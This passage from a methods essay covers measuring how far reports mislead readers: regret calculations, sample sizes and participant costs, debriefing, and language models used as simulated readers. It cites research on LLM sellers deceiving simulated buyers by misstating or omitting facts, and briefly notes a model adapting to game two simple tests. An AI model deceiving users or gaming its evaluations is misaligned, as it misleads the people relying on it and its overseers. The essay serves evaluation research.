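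Another way is to start from the facts the report leaves out and find the decisions they could improve most. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, offer a method for measuring this. They train one model to predict the outcome from people's decisions alone and another from those decisions plus the extra fact. They then calculate how much better a rational agent would do with the second model's predictions than with the first's, which is the most that the fact could add. If the difference is small, either the fact is irrelevant or people have already taken it into account.

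They applied the method to people judging whether videos were fake. People's judgements captured about 15 percent of the value of all the available information, compared with about 65 percent for an AI system's predictions. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved the people's judgements more than the system's predictions. This suggests that people were not making full use of flicker they could see, which a tester would not learn just by listing what the videos showed.

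They also ran an experiment in which 421 people estimated house prices, then revised their estimates after seeing an AI system's prediction. Two systems were about equally accurate, but one used two features that the researchers had made hard for people to interpret. Predictions from that system reduced people's error by 6.24 percentage points, compared with 5.96 for the other. The difference is in the expected direction, but it is small and the uncertainty intervals overlap, so it is only weak evidence that the calculated value of a fact predicts how much people gain from it.

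For the screen about charge, also knowing about voltage faults is worth an average of 3.75 units per job if a recall costs 5, 1.5 if it costs 20, and nothing if it costs 30 or more. A tester using the method would choose a recall cost of 5. This is a good way to find faults in the report, but the result would overstate the report's usual effect.

Sampling decisions at random keeps the tester from hand-picking them and can give a fair estimate of the average. The estimate still depends on the list the tester samples from, and a small sample can easily miss the range of recall costs in which the report does harm. Sampling some decisions from each band of recall costs would reduce this risk.

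A worst-case search finds the most harm the report could do under any costs. If all readers hold the same belief and a failure costs 100 units, the regret is greatest when the threshold is just on the wrong side of that belief. Here that happens at a recall cost slightly above 5 units, and the regret is nearly 25 units. If the worst-case regret is small, the report is safe for every choice between sending and recalling at that failure cost. Guo and colleagues propose a more general check over all proper scoring rules, for when nobody can say which decisions people will face.

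Almost any report that omits a relevant fact will lead readers to make some decision badly, so a large worst-case loss is not enough to show that the report is bad. The worst case is more useful for comparing reports of the same length. To judge how much harm a report does, I would use a weighted sample of real decisions instead.

 A weighted sample is better evidence of ordinary harm, while the two searches are better at finding faults to repair.

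### A decision with a defined best answer

For any decision tested, regret is meaningful only if one action is best on the evidence. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that the experimenter must therefore specify what is uncertain, how the information relates to it, which actions are available and how each action scores in each outcome. Participants need enough of this information to work out the best action in principle. Of 39 studies that claimed to find flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition.

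One of their examples is an imaginary study of flight bookings. Participants see details of a flight, an AI system's prediction of whether it will be delayed, and the system's confidence. They lose 50 cents each time they book a flight that is delayed or turn down one that is on time. But nobody tells them how often flights are delayed, and the confidence figure does not give the chance that this prediction is right. Even a rational participant could not calculate the chance of a delay, so the researchers cannot conclude that people trusted the system too much.

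The standard also separates bad decisions from bad luck. Carrying an umbrella on a day that turns out dry is not a mistake if the forecast justified it. Likewise, an operator who recalls a robot with a 30 percent chance of failure has chosen well, even if the old battery would have lasted.

Operators should be told what a recall and a failure cost, because differences in their guesses would otherwise obscure the effect of the report. But the tester should not supply the missing voltage data just to make the best action clear from the report, since the test is meant to measure the effect of that omission. The tester needs to know the best action given the full record to claim that the report leads to worse decisions than the record does, and the best action given the report alone to claim that operators misuse the report.

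Before recruiting anyone, the tester should also check that better information could improve the decision being tested. Wu and colleagues do this by calculating how much a rational agent gains from the information. In their example of salting a car park, the risk of frost never exceeds 16 percent. If the penalty for needless salting were 25 points instead of 10, salting would be worthwhile only when the risk was above 20 percent. Leaving the car park unsalted would then be the best choice every night, so an experiment could not show any benefit from a better chart.

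Hullman and colleagues describe an imaginary election study with a less obvious flaw. Participants decide whether to vote for their assigned candidate, at no cost, and earn 25 cents if the candidate wins. A computer draws the winner from the forecast, so their votes don't affect their pay. Even a display that helped them understand the forecast better could not help them earn more.

### Choosing items to get a result

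The most obvious objection to decision tests is that the experimenter can determine the result by choosing the decision. A critic of the battery line could set the recall cost at 6 and report a regret of 24, while the manufacturer could set it at 40 and report none. Choosing the texts has the same effect, as when Alessa and colleagues used summaries with extreme changes of tone.

The tester can reduce this problem by publishing the rule for choosing decisions before collecting answers, and by reporting the regret at every threshold. A published rule can still be biased, but if the tester also releases the readers' stated probabilities, critics can reweight the same data. Deliberately difficult cases are useful for finding faults, as long as the tester does not present their average as typical.

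### Stated choices and real ones

People may also choose differently when nothing is at stake. An operator in an experiment can recall every robot without delaying any orders. If operators in every group did this, the test would show no regret, even though the report might cause some on a real shift. Comparing groups removes a tendency that affects them all equally, but it can't reveal the report's effect on decisions if that tendency leads everyone to take the same action.

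Paying participants according to the costs in the task gives them a reason to take those costs seriously. Hullman and colleagues warn that the payment and the evaluation must use the same rule, because a choice that is best under one rule may be wrong under another. For example, operators paid a flat bonus for every robot that finished its job would have no reason to avoid expensive recalls. Probabilities are an exception if the tester collects them with a proper scoring rule. A participant who understands the rule does best by stating her real belief, so the tester can use her answer to calculate regret under other costs.

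Paying operators in an experiment still cannot reproduce the pressure of a busy shift. If work records exist, the tester can check whether operators made the same choices in the experiment as they did at work when recalls cost about the same.

### Keeping some decisions back

If a report's designers know which decisions a tester will use, they can improve the report's score without making it more informative. For example, if the test uses only a recall cost of 20, the two-line screen that groups faulty batteries with low ones has zero regret, so its designers have no reason to change it. But at a recall cost of 50, the same screen leads operators to send out low batteries that they should recall. The language model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for passing two simple tests adapted to them in a similar way.

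The tester should therefore keep some decisions secret and use them only for the final assessment. These hidden decisions need to differ from the published ones in more than wording. If a published decision uses a recall cost of 20, a hidden one with a cost of 21 would add almost nothing, while a cost of 50 would expose the problem. Some hidden decisions should also depend on other facts, such as which part to replace. If designers see the results on the hidden decisions after every revision, they will adapt to those too, so the tester needs to replace them from time to time.

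### Decisions nobody has thought of

It is harder to do well on belief questions by fitting a report to one decision, and the answers remain useful when circumstances change. If the warehouse buys spare robots and the cost of a recall falls from 40 to 10, a tester who recorded readers' probabilities can calculate that the regret has risen from zero to 20. A tester who recorded only readers' choices at the old cost would have to run the experiment again.

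However, belief questions can count errors that harm nobody. An operator who puts a risk at one in a million when it is one in ten million is wrong by a factor of ten, but may never face a decision that depends on the difference. Levinstein's weights reduce this problem by giving little importance to thresholds that people are unlikely to meet, but the score then depends again on someone's forecast of future decisions. Keeping a small weight on every threshold is a reasonable compromise, because it prevents a report from getting a perfect score while its readers hold a false belief.

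The tester must still choose which beliefs to ask about. Levinstein points out that people are far more likely to act on a belief about rain than on one about whether the number of grains of sand in the Sahara is odd. For any choice between two actions that depends only on whether there is a failure, the tester need only ask the operator how likely failure is. Her answer won't show whether she thinks the fault is in the battery or the motor, and she would need to know where the fault is before ordering a part.

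## What testing with human readers costs

For each belief or decision an experiment measures, the tester needs answers from enough people to distinguish the report's effect from chance. The number needed depends mostly on the size of the effect the tester wants to detect.

### How many readers

Suppose 40 percent of the operators who read a corrected battery line still wrongly believe that the battery is in good order. The tester wants to know whether "battery charge is normal" raises this to 50 percent. Researchers usually accept a 5 percent risk of reporting a difference when there is none. They also usually aim for 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference that is real. If the two shares are p and q, each group needs about

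n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent risk and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. The term in square brackets measures how much yes-or-no answers vary from person to person. Here n is 7.85 × 0.49 / 0.01, or about 385 readers in each group.

Detecting a rise from 40 to 45 percent would take about 1,530 readers per group, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number needed. With only 20 people in each group, a difference has to be about 43 points to be detected, such as a rise from 28 to 71 percent. This helps explain why Russo and colleagues could not confirm the 28-point difference for Kellogg's cereal, since groups that small would miss a real effect of that size more than half the time.

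Testing 50 reports on one decision, with two groups of 385 readers for each report, takes 38,500 judgements. Even if none of the reports is misleading, 50 tests at the 5 percent level will produce two or three false alarms on average. A tester who wants to call particular reports misleading could divide the 5 percent risk among the 50 tests, which requires stronger evidence for each one. Each group would then need about 837 readers instead of 385.

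### What the readers cost

Many researchers recruit readers through Prolific, an online service for finding paid participants. According to Prolific's *What is your pricing?*, researchers must pay participants at least $8 an hour, and the company recommends at least $12. Prolific adds a fee of 33.3 percent for universities and non-profits or 42.857 percent for companies.

If reading a short report and answering one question takes two minutes, 38,500 judgements take 1,283 hours. The table gives the cost to the nearest $100. For experts, it uses the starting rates that Prolific's *Introducing Domain Experts* recommends and assumes that the standard fees apply.

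| Readers | Pay per hour | Total for a university | Total for a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public, lowest allowed pay | $8 | $13,700 | $14,700 |
| General public, recommended pay | $12 | $20,500 | $22,000 |
| Scientists and programmers | $50 | $85,600 | $91,700 |
| Healthcare professionals | $100 | $171,100 | $183,300 |

Experts can cost even more outside such a service. Massachusetts's guidance for studies of how people use the state's services allows payments of up to $250 an hour to highly specialised participants such as doctors. At that rate, the same judgements would cost about $321,000 before any fees. Finding enough experts may be harder than paying them. If each doctor judged ten reports, the experiment would need 3,850 doctors, whereas Boutron and colleagues recruited 300 clinicians for their trial of spin in abstracts.

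Paying readers the minimum can also make the data worse. Prolific cites a controlled study by Ritchey, Jimenez-Gomez and Podlesnik (2023), in which higher pay reduced drop-out and improved the data, while extra instructions and warnings made no measurable difference. It also cites Aksoy and Nevo (2025), who found that the lowest rate a person will accept is related to traits such as attention span, so a badly paid study attracts an unusual set of readers. To avoid this, their research suggests paying about $12.50 an hour for studies of up to 15 minutes and about $16 an hour for studies of 30 minutes. Prolific earns a percentage of what researchers pay, so it benefits when they pay more, but the argument that low pay affects who takes part is sound.

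Readers of the full source cost much more than readers of the report because they have more to read. If the source takes 20 minutes and the report two, each source reader costs ten times as much. The tester can then save money by recruiting more readers for the report than for the source. About 800 report readers and 253 source readers give the same precision as 385 of each, for about a fifth less money. If several systems have summarised the same source, one full-source group can serve as the comparison for all their reports.

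### Why more readers do not make up for few reports

Testing whether one report misleads people takes a different experiment from testing whether the system that wrote it tends to produce misleading reports. Suppose the warehouse software can write thousands of status lines, and a tester shows one of them to 38,500 people. The tester will get a very precise result for that line but learn almost nothing about the others.

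The reason is that reports differ in how much they mislead. Call the standard deviation of these differences s. If a tester measures m reports with n readers in each of two groups, the typical error (standard error) in the system's average effect is

√[(s² + 0.49/n) / m]

Adding readers reduces only the second term in the round brackets, while adding reports reduces the whole expression. The table shows four ways to divide the same 38,500 judgements, assuming that s is 10 percentage points.

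| Reports | Readers per group for each report | Typical error in the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,250 | 10.0 points |
| 5 | 3,850 | 4.5 points |
| 50 | 385 | 1.5 points |
| 550 | 35 | 0.7 points |

With 550 reports, the tester could estimate the average precisely but could not tell which reports misled readers, because chance alone would make each report's result vary by about 12 points.

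The table also ignores the work of preparing each report. Someone must establish the facts, write a fair question and produce a corrected version. If this costs C dollars for each report, and one reader in each group costs c dollars in total, the most efficient number of readers per group is

n = √[(0.49 / s²) × (C / c)]

If preparation takes two hours of a specialist's time at $50 an hour, C is $100. At the recommended pay for the general public, c is about $1.07 for a university, and n comes to 68. The original plan of 50 reports and 385 readers per group would cost about $25,500, including preparation. The same money would pay for 148 reports with 68 readers per group, and the typical error would fall from 1.5 points to 1.1.

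The tester will not know s in advance but can estimate it from a pilot study, after subtracting the variation expected from chance. If the reports have very similar effects, adding more reports helps less and the best value of n is higher.

These calculations assume that the tester draws reports at random from those the system writes in actual use. A hundred reports about batteries would not show how the system describes motors. Reader experiments often use few texts because each one takes work to prepare. Wang and colleagues' study of AI summaries, for example, had 278 participants but only four products, so its results are better evidence about those products than about shopping summaries in general.

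### Asking each reader about several reports

Every participant has to read the instructions, give consent and answer background questions. If this takes three minutes and participants earn $12 an hour, paying 38,500 people for one two-minute judgement each would cost $38,500 before fees. Getting the same number of judgements from 3,850 people, ten each, would cost about $17,700. The saving would be smaller if the longer session required a higher hourly rate.

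Longer sessions don't necessarily make many people drop out. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked people in the UK for their opinions on three topics, before and after they read Reddit comments. Of the 430 people recruited, 33 left at the consent form or during the first topic, and only five left during the other two. The 391 who finished on time provided 1,173 measurements of opinion change.

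However, answers from the same person are related, as in the purchase experiment by Alessa and colleagues. The 1,173 measurements may therefore be weaker evidence than answers from 1,173 different people. Pohl and colleagues allowed for this in part of their analysis with a mixed-effects model, which estimates each person's general tendency separately from the factors under study.

Counterbalancing, which Russo and colleagues also used, removes much of the same problem through the study's design. Each reader sees some reports in the original version and others in the corrected one, so an unusually trusting reader affects both conditions, and her effect largely cancels out of the average. Randomising the order of the reports also keeps tiredness from affecting one report more than another.

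Readers learn from earlier reports even when the order is counterbalanced. An operator who reads "voltage is unstable" in one corrected line may wonder about the voltage when the next line, an uncorrected one, mentions only charge. The uncorrected line would then mislead her less than it would on a normal shift. The reports in one session should therefore concern different subjects, and the tester should check whether the effect is the same when a report is the first one a person reads. That check is weak with ten reports per person, because only a tenth of the answers are about the first report.

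### Stopping early

A tester who collects answers in batches can stop as soon as the result is clear. Prolific charges only for places that participants fill, and returns the rest of the money when a researcher stops a study.

Each extra look at the data raises the risk of a false alarm. If there is no real difference, someone who tests at the 5 percent level after each of five equal batches, and stops at the first significant result, will still report one about 14 percent of the time. The tester can keep the overall rate at 5 percent by fixing the number of looks in advance and using a stricter threshold at each.

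In the battery example, a tester could check the results after 214 readers per group and again after 427, requiring a p-value below about 0.029 each time. If the line raises false belief from 40 to 50 percent, the study will stop at the first check nearly half the time and use 328 readers per group on average, compared with 385 in a fixed design. If the line has no effect, the study will use about 421 per group on average. Checking early reduces the number of readers more for badly misleading reports, because if the true rise were 20 points, the study would almost always stop at the first check.

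Early stopping also exaggerates effects. A study passes the standard at 214 readers per group only if the observed difference is more than 10 points. When the true difference is 10 points, every study that stops there with a positive result will overestimate it. A tester who needs an accurate estimate of harm as well as a verdict should continue to the planned end.

### Testing some messages and predicting the rest

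Nobody could test every headline on a large website this way. In a 2024 study in *Science*, Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand wanted to know how far material on Facebook had discouraged Americans from getting a COVID-19 vaccine. They measured how a sample of headlines affected people and used the results to predict the effects of thousands more.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two experiments. In one, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. The other repeated the procedure with 10,122 people and 90 widely shared articles about vaccines. Participants said how willing they were to be vaccinated before and after reading. A single piece of misinformation reduced their willingness by 1.5 percentage points on average, but the effect varied substantially between items.

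Because the effect was so small, the researchers had to combine results across headlines. They would have needed about 17,000 people per group to detect a 1.5-point effect for one headline by comparing yes-or-no answers from separate groups, but they had 18,725 people for all 130 headlines. They reduced the noise by also asking each person beforehand and comparing that person's later answers with the earlier ones.

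Other people then rated the headlines on features such as how surprising, plausible and familiar they were, and how strongly they suggested the vaccine was harmful to health. Only the suggestion of harm consistently predicted a headline's effect. False headlines reduced willingness more than true ones, but falsity no longer made a significant difference once the researchers took the suggestion of harm into account.

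According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), researchers used people's ratings and language software to predict the effect of 13,206 web links that Facebook users saw in early 2021, then combined each prediction with the link's number of views. Links that fact-checkers had flagged received only 0.3 percent of the 2.7 billion views. The researchers estimated that unflagged content casting doubt on the vaccine reduced people's willingness to get vaccinated 46 times as much in total as flagged misinformation did, even though flagged misinformation did more harm per view.

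The most-viewed link was a mainstream news story about a doctor who died two weeks after vaccination. Its headline implied that the vaccine was responsible, but the article said the cause was uncertain. It received 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. A tester with a limited budget should therefore choose reports by how misleading they look and sample widely read ones more heavily.

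Testing all 13,206 links with 385 readers each would have taken more than five million people. The researchers avoided this by using a model to predict the results for untested headlines, but its predictions may fail for headlines unlike the 130 in the experiments. The method is also better at estimating a total than at judging one headline, because errors in individual predictions partly cancel when the researchers add them up. The errors do not cancel if the model is wrong in the same direction about most headlines, or about the few with the most views.

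The step from intentions to behaviour adds more uncertainty. VaccineNation estimates that willingness would have been 2.3 points higher among Facebook's 233 million US users without this content. The researchers translated that into about three million more vaccinated people, but nobody observed those decisions. The total effect of vaccine content on Facebook could also be larger, because the data covered only links, not videos, photographs or plain text posts.

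To use this method for status lines, a tester could measure how 100 lines affect operators, have other people rate how strongly every line suggests that the machine is sound, and use the ratings to predict the effect of the unmeasured lines. The tester should leave some measured lines out of the calculation and check the predictions against them.

### Questions that change the answers

A question can reveal a fact that the report left out. If the tester asks "How likely is the unstable voltage to stop the robot?", operators who read only about the charge will learn of the fault from the question. Those who read the corrected line already know about it, so the question narrows the gap between the two groups' answers and makes the original line look less misleading. It is safer to ask operators first what they would do, then how likely a failure is, and last about the voltage, without letting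 them return to earlier answers.

Asking the same question before and after reading, as in the vaccine study, requires fewer participants but has a similar drawback. A person who has just given an opinion may repeat it to appear consistent, or may guess that the researcher wants to see a change. The tester can measure these effects by omitting the first question for a random part of each group. People who took part in an earlier version of the test should not take part in a later one, because they may remember what the report left out.

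### Inattentive participants

Participants who answer at random make the groups look more alike. If one in ten picked yes or no by chance, the measured rates of false belief in the two groups would be 41 and 50 percent instead of 40 and 50. The tester would then need about 477 readers per group, 24 percent more, to keep the same power. If one in five answered at random, each group would need about 605.

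Testers often include an attention check, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer. Prolific lets researchers refuse payment for failed checks or exceptionally fast answers only under specific conditions, and advises them to do so as little as possible. The check should come before the report, because a dull or confusing version may cause more people to fail a later check, and removing them would make the groups no longer comparable.

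Testers also need to separate people who ignore the question, whose answers are useless, from people who skim the report. Many real operators skim, and if skimming makes them more likely to be misled, a tester who removes every fast reader will underestimate the harm.

### Participants who answer with a language model

Some participants may copy the report and question into a chatbot and submit its answer. Pohl and colleagues call this "LLM pollution" and mention it as a threat to online research. Attention checks offer little protection, since a capable chatbot can follow simple instructions.

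Chatbot answers can do more damage than random ones. A chatbot that gives the same answer whichever version of the report it receives dilutes the measured difference between versions, as inattentive people do. But a chatbot may also respond to the wording differently from a person, which would push the estimate in one direction. The six models that Pohl and colleagues tested changed their opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. Collecting more answers would make the estimate more precise but no closer to what people believe.

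Researchers on Prolific may reject an answer that fails an authenticity check, again under specific conditions. A one-click answer leaves a tester little to examine, so it helps to ask some people to explain their choice in writing, although a chatbot can write an explanation too. Repeating part of the experiment under supervision would provide stronger evidence. According to the Massachusetts guidance, participants in moderated sessions are usually paid $60 to $100 an hour, so 100 people for half an hour would cost $3,000 to $5,000, plus the moderators' time. With 100 people, a tester could detect a difference of about 15 points from the online results, but not one of three or four.

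### Telling people that they were misled

An experiment on misleading reports deliberately gives some people false beliefs, so the tester has a duty to debrief them by explaining what was wrong and giving them the facts. Even a small average effect can do real harm. If willingness to be vaccinated falls by 1.5 percentage points, that means 15 fewer willing people per thousand readers.

Pohl and colleagues first told participants only that they would read selected messages, then revealed after collecting the data that the comments came from Reddit and might have contained false information. Waiting stops early participants from telling later ones the purpose of the study. It also leaves any false beliefs uncorrected for longer, which matters more for advice about a medicine than for an opinion on penalty shootouts, one of the topics in that study. If the material could affect someone's health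 or money, the tester should debrief each person at the end of the session or use an invented product.

Participants need to know which belief to correct, so a general warning that some of the material may have been false is not enough. An operator who read "battery charge is normal" needs to know that the voltage was unstable and that the line did not cover voltage. The tester can check that the explanation worked by asking some participants the original question again. People who leave halfway miss the explanation on the last page, so the tester should send it to them separately.

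Debriefing is cheap. One extra minute for each of 3,850 participants would cost $770 at $12 an hour, before fees. But debriefed participants know how the report misled them, so they can't serve as fresh readers of a new version.

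## AI readers in place of human readers

An AI reader is a language model that is given a report and asked what a reader would believe or choose. Each session starts afresh, so the model can read every new version of a report as if for the first time, which a debriefed participant cannot do. A session also usually costs much less than a paid participant. Xu and colleagues used an AI reader to read the full records of coding agents, which would have exhausted most people. Researchers have to give the same texts to AI readers and people to find out whether the AI readers' answers are a good guide to people's.

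### How to run the test

The tester gives the model the report and a short description of the reader's situation, but not the source. The tester asks for a probability, such as the chance that the battery will fail on the next job, or for a choice between sending the robot out and recalling it. Because a model's answers can vary, the tester repeats the question in several new sessions and averages the answers. The tester compares the average with the known truth, or with the same model's answers in sessions where it had the full record.

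If a model answers 0.08 after reading "battery charge is normal" and 0.29 after reading the full record, the belief gap is 0.21. Using the same model for both conditions cancels any general tendency it has to answer too high or too low. But the comparison can go wrong if the model handles the long record badly, as the small model did in the code search tested by Xie and colleagues. If the tester knows the truth, it is a safer standard than the model's answer after reading the full record.

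The model may also have learned the relevant facts in training, in which case its answer reveals little about the report. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) was based in part on events from after the models' training data ended, so the models were less likely to recall a published fact-check. A session without the report also helps, because it shows how the model would have answered anyway.

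The tester must also decide whether to ask an AI reader for its own belief, such as how likely the battery is to fail, or for its prediction of what a typical operator would believe. The first answer reflects the model's own knowledge of batteries. A model that knows a lot about voltage may be hard to mislead and still predict correctly that operators will be misled, so evidence about how well one kind of question works doesn't settle how well the other does.

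### Belief misalignment and deceptive regret

In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) measured deception by its effect on a simulated listener. They had language models talk to each other in four situations, including one in which a seller tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. Five yes-or-no facts describe the house, such as whether it has a garage. In each message the seller can state a fact correctly, state it wrongly or leave it out.

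This listener, like the one in the work of Andreas and colleagues, updates its beliefs by Bayes's rule after each message and takes the action with the highest expected reward. But it is naive, and assumes that each statement the speaker makes about a fact is true with probability 1 − ε, where ε is small. For example, if it starts with a probability of 0.5 that there is a garage and ε is 0.1, being told that there is one raises that probability to 0.9.

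The researchers compare two measures of what happens to these beliefs. Let φ be the list of true facts, with 1 for yes and 0 for no, bᵗ the listener's beliefs after the speaker's first t messages, and n the total number of messages the speaker sends. The double bars mean the sum of the absolute differences over all the facts.

Deceptive regret = (1/n) Σ ‖bᵗ − bᵗ⁻¹‖

Belief misalignment = (1/n) ( ‖φ − bⁿ‖ − ‖φ − b⁰‖ )

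Deceptive regret measures how far the listener's beliefs move. Despite its name, it is not a form of decision regret, because it involves no choice or loss. Belief misalignment measures how much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end than at the start.

The first battery example shows the difference. Without a report, the operators estimated a 15 percent chance of failure on average, but the true chance was 30 percent.

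| Line on the screen | Estimate after reading | Deceptive regret | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Battery charge is normal" | 0.05 | 0.10 | +0.10 |
| "Battery charge is normal, voltage is unstable" | 0.28 | 0.13 | −0.13 |

The corrected line scores worse on deceptive regret because it moved beliefs further. The formula for deceptive regret does not include the truth, so the measure cannot distinguish a correction from a deception. For example, Abdulhai and colleagues describe a conversation in which a seller tells the truth about every feature of a house to a buyer who began with two mistaken beliefs and ends with none. Deceptive regret in this conversation is 2.0, near the top of its usual range for that task, while belief misalignment is −0.67.

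Belief misalignment is equivalent to the no-report comparison, so it has the same weakness. It would give a score of zero to a report that, like the Carlton advertisement, keeps readers from correcting an error they already held.

The researchers also excluded cases in which a reader infers one thing from another, because human annotators would have found such dialogues hard to judge reliably. These cases matter most for reports that are true but misleading. In the researchers' example, a seller truthfully says that a house has many bathrooms, and the buyer wrongly concludes that it has many bedrooms. The operator makes the same kind of inference from charge to condition.

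### Agreement with ratings of deceptiveness

To check the measures, Abdulhai and colleagues asked 20 people to rate how deceptive 60 of the dialogues were, from 1 to 5. They then calculated each measure's correlation with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

| Measure | Correlation with people's ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | 0.738 |
| Share of messages an AI judge calls deceptive | 0.672 |
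| Share of messages an AI judge calls false | 0.609 |
| AI judge's rating of deceptiveness | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment did best, but its lead over deceptive regret is small. With 60 dialogues, the margin of error around 0.788 is about 0.67 to 0.87.

A more serious limitation is that the raters judged how deceptive the speaker was but were not asked what they themselves had come to believe about the house. These can differ widely. An operator who takes "battery charge is normal" to mean that the battery is sound would rate the line as honest, especially if it fooled her completely. Someone who knew about the voltage fault might call the same line deceptive without being misled at all. To validate the measure as a substitute for human readers, researchers would need to put people in the buyer's place and ask them whether the house has a garage.

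It is also unclear whether the model that supplied the beliefs had been given the true facts. According to the paper, the judging model received them for every measure, while a separate listener model saw only the dialogue and the listener's private information. But an appendix describes the judge answering the questions about beliefs. If it did, it was estimating what a buyer would believe after being given the facts, rather than reading the dialogue as a buyer would. A tester who copies the method should keep the facts out of the prompt and use them only in the calculation.

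The prompt asked for a whole number, and the published examples record each belief as 0 or 1. If a buyer's confidence in a garage fell from 95 to 55 percent, her recorded belief would therefore not change.

One of the examples suggests that the AI reader also made mistakes. In it, a charity worker talks at length about a planned kitchen in Kenya and avoids the charity's weak points. The paper attributes the high misalignment score to omissions that led the donor to believe, for instance, that the charity had already helped 100 children. But the recorded beliefs show that the donor thought so before the conversation. The score rose instead because the donor came to believe that the charity had high overheads, which the worker never mentioned, and stopped believing in the planned kitchen. Either the AI reader misread the conversation or the published record contains an error.

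### AI readers matched one to one with people

Pohl and colleagues compared AI readers with the 391 people who finished their study of Reddit comments. The participants rated their opinions on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The researchers gave each of six models the three comments that one person read on a topic, along with that person's starting opinion, familiarity with the topic, demographic details and personality scores. Each model then predicted that person's final opinion.

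| Model | Average difference (person minus AI) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash-Preview | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude-Opus-4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 0.12 | 0.90 |

The middle column shows whether a model's predictions were too high or too low on average. Only Llama's difference was statistically significant after correction for testing six models. The last column shows how far a typical prediction was from the person's answer, in either direction. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference but the second-largest errors, because its overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. Some differences also cancelled out between topics, so a tester who looks only at the overall average could miss opposite errors on different reports.

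All six models differed from people in the same three ways. They generally predicted too many neutral opinions and too few strong ones. They changed position more often than people did, but usually by a small step, whereas people tended to stay where they were or move further. Their rankings of which comments were most convincing were almost uncorrelated with those of the people they were imitating (correlations between −0.04 and 0.02).

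The result for rankings may make the models look worse than they are, because people disagreed a good deal about which comments were convincing, and no model could predict a ranking that depended mostly on personal taste. But each model ranked the comments in much the same way whichever person it was imitating, so its answers hid how much people disagreed. A tester would have little reason to trust an AI reader's answer about which sentence in a report misleads people.

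The simulations also depended on knowing what each person thought beforehand. When the models had to guess the starting opinion from the other details, they got the distribution of opinions wrong, and all six then gave final opinions that differed systematically from people's. Removing the demographic and personality details had no consistent effect in the three models tested this way. For the battery line, this suggests that describing an operator as a 40-year-old woman with ten years' experience would help less than asking real operators how likely a failure is before they read anything. The no-report condition may therefore need human participants even if AI readers are used in the other conditions.

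The wording of the question affected some models more than people. Half the participants saw a statement in favour of a universal basic income and half saw the opposite statement. After reading the comments, people's support fell by 0.43 points with the favourable wording and 0.36 with the unfavourable wording. For Gemini, the falls were 0.54 and 0.05. A tester should therefore ask an AI reader both how likely the battery is to fail and how likely it is to finish the job, and check that the answers agree.

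### False claims and common myths

An advertisement or a report can mislead by relying on a false belief that people already have. An AI reader may not share that belief. Koopman and Zuccon (2025), in *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths*, gave four models 50 popular myths, such as the claim that we use only 10 percent of our brains, and asked whether each was true. The models accepted between 8 and 24 percent of the myths, while people in earlier research used for comparison believed 51 to 63 percent.

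The researchers then gave each model a passage that argued for the myth, which a language model had written for the purpose.

| Model | Myths accepted without a passage (%) | Myths accepted with a supporting passage (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24 | 41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 22 | 65 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 8 | 51 |
| Llama-4-17B | 8 | 4 |

Three of the four models were much easier to persuade than their first answers suggested. An AI reader could therefore miss the harm in a report that merely fails to correct a common misconception, but still accept a false claim that a report argues for. The study had no people read the supporting passages, so it can't show whether the models were easier or harder to persuade than human readers.

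While these models answered for themselves, *BeliefSim* (Borah, Khan and colleagues, 2026) asked seven models to predict whether a particular person would believe a claim. In one dataset, 409 people had judged the same 100 claims. The best method predicted their answers with an average accuracy of 90.9 percent, but the models scored 88.9 percent without any information about the person. Nearly all of their accuracy must therefore have come from the claims, which most people probably judged the same way.

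The other set contained rumours about news events and natural disasters, and each of 318 people had judged three of them. Predictions of their judgments were 56.8 percent accurate without information about the person. Accuracy rose to 65.6 percent when the prompt included demographic details and the typical beliefs of that demographic group, but demographic details alone made the predictions worse. Because the researchers report the most successful of several belief profiles, the improvement might be smaller on new data. They also found that the models best at telling true claims from false ones were not always the best at predicting people's judgments, so a more knowledgeable model is not necessarily a better substitute for a human reader.

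### From belief to choice

A tester who wants to know what readers would do could ask the AI reader for a choice as well as a belief, but the two seem more closely linked in models' answers than in people's. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) took three surveys in which a total of 1,571 people said whether they believed various false claims and whether they would share them, then gave models each person's profile and asked them the same questions.

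| Survey | Correlation between believing and sharing, people | Same correlation, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public health (US) | 0.61 | 0.93 |
| Climate change (US) | 0.42 | 0.96 |
| Pandemic politics (South Korea) | 0.34 | 0.75 |

People share claims they doubt, perhaps to amuse or warn their friends, and don't share some that they believe. The simulated people hardly ever did either. Their answers were also much too predictable. A statistical model based on the profiles explained 58 to 87 percent of the variation in the simulated people's answers, compared with 4 to 23 percent for real people's answers.

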